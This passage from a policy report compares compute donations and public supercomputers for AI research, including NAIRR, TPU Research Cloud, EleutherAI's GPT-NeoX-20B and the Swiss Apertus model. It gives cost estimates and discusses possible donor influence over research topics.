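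| Arrangement | Size | Cost to researchers | Main terms | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU Research Cloud | More than 1,000 devices, shared | TPUs free, other cloud services at normal prices | Share results, give Google feedback, follow its AI Principles | Support for EleutherAI, among others |
| CoreWeave and EleutherAI | 96 A100s for about 2,750 hours | Free | Public release a week after the model's commercial launch | GPT-NeoX-20B, an open model |
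| NAIRR | Public computers, plus donations that include $20 million of Azure credits | Free | Short proposal and peer review | More than 800 research projects |
| Alignment Project | Up to £5 million of Amazon cloud credits | Free, alongside grants of £50,000 to £1 million | Work on risks from misaligned AI | First grants in 2025 |
| Alps and Apertus | 4,096 GPUs for about 90 days | Publicly owned machine | Fully open model | Apertus, with 70 billion parameters |

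Google began its program of free TPUs for researchers with 1,000 devices, each capable of up to 180 trillion operations per second, according to Google's *Introducing the TensorFlow Research Cloud*. Together they were about as fast as 180 H100s. Google's newer devices are faster, but its *TPU Research Cloud* still gives the program's size as "more than 1,000". A version 4 device costs about $13 an hour at the list price in Manning's *Appendix C. Using Google Cloud TPUs*, so a free month on one is worth about $9,400. The quota is temporary, and participants pay for storage and for the ordinary virtual machines that control the TPUs, according to Google's *FAQ*.

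EleutherAI started in July 2020 to make a public equivalent of GPT-3. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) describes the largest model from that effort, which has 20 billion parameters. Training ran for 1,830 hours on 96 of CoreWeave's A100 GPUs, and scaling and testing took another 920 hours, for a total of about 264,000 GPU-hours. By the usual estimate, training used about 5.7 × 10²² operations, less than a fifth of GPT-3's total.

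The donated computing was enough for one large training run, with little left over to correct mistakes. Black and colleagues did not have enough to try different training settings at full size, so they estimated the settings from the values OpenAI had published for GPT-3. They also found an error in the model's code too late to restart the run. Smaller tests suggested the error was harmless, but a lab with more machines could have checked at full scale.

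CoreWeave got a product and publicity in return. On February 2, 2022, CoreWeave (2022) announced that customers could already use the model through GooseAI, a paid service it was launching with a partner. A week later, EleutherAI released the weights for anyone to download. EleutherAI (2022) described the delay as a thank-you to its donors.

The National Science Foundation launched the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) as a pilot in January 2024. Microsoft promised $20 million in Azure credits, and Nvidia promised $24 million of computing on its DGX Cloud. Voltage Park, a smaller cloud company, offered a million GPU-hours, enough to run 114 GPUs for a year. EleutherAI also donated 100,000 GPU-hours.

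The dollar values of donated credits probably overstate what they cost the donors. In 2016, Microsoft expected supplying OpenAI to cost it less than half the list price, so $20 million of Azure credits may cost it far less than $20 million.

The NAIRR Pilot sets no upper limit on requests, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, but the donated machines limit the size of each experiment. Microsoft recommends its Azure machines for models that can train on a single server with at most four A100 or two H100 GPUs. A team can request several servers, but only to run separate jobs in parallel.

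Donations can also stop. In September 2025, slides from the NAIRR Pilot (2025) listed the cloud offers from Nvidia, Amazon and Google as "On Pause", while Microsoft, IBM and Voltage Park's offers were still open. NSF has since awarded $35 million over five years for a permanent operations center, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center. The center will run a national portal, coordinate the donors and train users, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026). That work should make existing computers easier to use, but it does not include buying a large new cluster. NAIRR also has no permanent basis in law, though MeriTalk reported that senators reintroduced a bill in 2026 to create one.

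The Alignment Project fund has grown from £15 million to more than £27 million, according to the UK AI Security Institute. Its backers include Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The UK government said Amazon's credits would allow experiments "beyond typical academic reach". Most of the funded work is probably still in progress, so it is too early to judge the results.

### Training a model on a public supercomputer

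Apertus is the best evidence that researchers can train a large model without a commercial cloud. Staff at the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre worked on the model with ETH Zurich and EPFL, using the centre's Alps supercomputer. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) calls it the first academic achievement of its kind at 70 billion parameters. The team first had to fix storage bottlenecks and make the network between machines more stable.

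Training the largest version on 15 trillion tokens took 6.74 × 10²⁴ operations, according to *Apertus* (2025). That is about 22 times the computation used to train GPT-3 and two thirds of the European Union's systemic-risk threshold. The main run used about 6 million GPU-hours, not counting failures and some other overheads. The team estimated that 4,096 GPUs could repeat it in about 90 days if the system worked properly, which is 8.8 million GPU-hours including overheads.

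For a new version in October 2026, the team continued training its existing models instead of starting from scratch. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that the logged training runs used roughly 2 million GPU-hours.

Researchers who use a public machine do not have to share usage data with a company that sells competing models, but they still depend on commercial suppliers. Alps uses Nvidia chips, and employees of Nvidia and the computer maker HPE helped prepare it for AI training.

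The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) predicted that public investment would give researchers much better access to computing without meaningfully closing the gap with companies. Apertus fits both parts of that prediction. If half of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025 could have worked on one job at 40% utilization, it would have trained Apertus in less than six hours.

### What a typical grant can pay for

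Suppose a researcher receives a grant of four A100s for 30 days, or 2,880 GPU-hours. Khandelwal and colleagues found that reserving eight A100s on Amazon's cloud for five years cost about $650,000, or $1.86 per GPU-hour. At that rate the grant is worth about $5,350. Someone renting for only a month would normally pay more.

The table shows what different jobs would cost at the same rate. EleutherAI designed the open Pythia models for research, and their training times come from Khandelwal and colleagues' tests. The figure for GPT-NeoX-20B is its actual training time. The other rows assume the chips run at 40% of their rated speed.

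| Job | A100-hours | Cost | Time on four A100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens | 9 | $17 | 2.3 hours |
| Train Pythia-1B from scratch | 1,728 | $3,200 | 18 days |
| Train Pythia-6.9B from scratch | 16,320 | $30,000 | 170 days |
| Train GPT-NeoX-20B | 176,000 | $327,000 | 5 years |
| Train the largest Apertus model | 15 million | $28 million | 430 years |
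| Perform 10²⁶ operations | 224 million | $416 million | 6,400 years |

The grant would be enough for hundreds of fine-tuning experiments, which train a finished model a little further on new data. It would also let the researcher study the largest Apertus model, whose 140 gigabytes of weights fit on four A100s with 80 gigabytes each. It would be enough to train a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch once, with some time left over. The times in the last three rows are hypothetical, because four GPUs would not have enough memory to train those models.

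Even the Alignment Project's £5 million in Amazon credits would not pay for a frontier training run. At $1.30 to the pound, they would buy about 3.5 million A100-hours, less than a quarter of the computing needed to train Apertus.

A government that wants to support steady academic use may do better to buy machines than cloud time. Khandelwal and colleagues put the price of owning an eight-GPU A100 server at less than $200,000, under a third of the cost of reserving one on Amazon's cloud. Paying for power and staff would narrow that gap. Cloud credits are more useful for a short burst of work that needs more machines than a university has.

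### What safety research needs

Much safety research needs a model's weights but not much computing. In mechanistic interpretability, for example, researchers examine the numbers inside a model to work out how it produces its answers, partly in the hope of catching deceptive behavior early. Others fine-tune a model to see how easily its safeguards can be removed, or test whether it has memorized private data. Black and colleagues wrote that people could run GPT-NeoX-20B on a single A6000, a workstation GPU that cost about $4,800 in 2024. For this kind of work, a lab may help outside researchers more by releasing weights than by donating computing credits.

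Other questions are about how training shapes a model. To find out if leaving dangerous material out of the training data makes a model safer, a researcher has to train at least two models that differ only in their data. Small models may not be enough, because some abilities appear only in larger ones. Khandelwal and colleagues give an example of what happens when few groups can run such comparisons. Researchers credited the success of CLIP, a 2021 OpenAI model that links images and text, largely to its training objective, and it took three years for controlled experiments to show that the objective mattered less than they had thought.

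Open training records can replace some of these experiments. EleutherAI published a copy of GPT-NeoX-20B for every 1,000 of its 150,000 training steps, so researchers can see when the model picked up a particular ability without training it again. Finding out what it would have learned from different data takes another large run, and a machine like Alps would help most with that.

More computing does not let outside researchers examine a model that its developer keeps private. OpenAI promised NAIRR users up to $1 million in credits for research on safety, evaluations and social impacts, but these credits only let researchers send prompts to the models and study the answers. They cannot inspect the weights, compare a model with earlier versions from its training, or see how the lab's own staff use it. Answering questions about the most capable systems often requires the kind of internal access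 that Anthropic gave METR.

### Lock-in and influence over research topics

Credits seem to make academics much less dependent on a provider than large contracts make AI labs. Researchers who get free TPUs can use common software such as PyTorch, which also runs on GPUs, and most academics have no cloud budget once their credits run out. They look more dependent on Nvidia, since it made all ten of the most common GPU types in the papers that Hao and colleagues studied. For most grant holders, losing a donor's support before they finish is a greater danger than dependence.

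Donors openly influence what researchers study. Microsoft offered NAIRR researchers up to $3.5 million in Azure credits for work on drug discovery, new materials or chip design, according to AIM-AHEAD's *NAIRR Pilot Deep Partnerships Now Accepting Project Submissions* (2025). Anthropic offered ten researchers working on climate change access to Claude. These subjects are worthwhile, but neither offer supports research into problems with the donor's own models. OpenAI's credits for safety research are an exception.

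Donors might also have less visible influence. According to 2026 slides from the NAIRR Pilot, after peer reviewers choose projects, a committee with a representative from every provider matches the projects to machines. A provider might use its seat to avoid a project that is critical of it, or merely to point out that the project needs a different type of chip. Similarly, Anthropic and OpenAI help pay for the Alignment Project, whose grant holders may criticize them. The UK AI Security Institute runs the fund, which should give grant holders some protection.

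There is no good evidence that donors have used these programs to suppress or redirect research. Google requires participants to share their results, which makes suppression harder. CoreWeave had a commercial interest in GPT-NeoX-20B, but EleutherAI had planned to build open models before the donation and published the weights as it had promised.

The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because few people have the data to look for it. A proper test would compare accepted proposals with rejected ones and check whether researchers with credits criticize their donors less than similar researchers without credits. Published papers are a poor substitute because readers often cannot tell who paid for the work. Hao and colleagues found that only 15.3% of the papers they examined named both the funding agency and its country.
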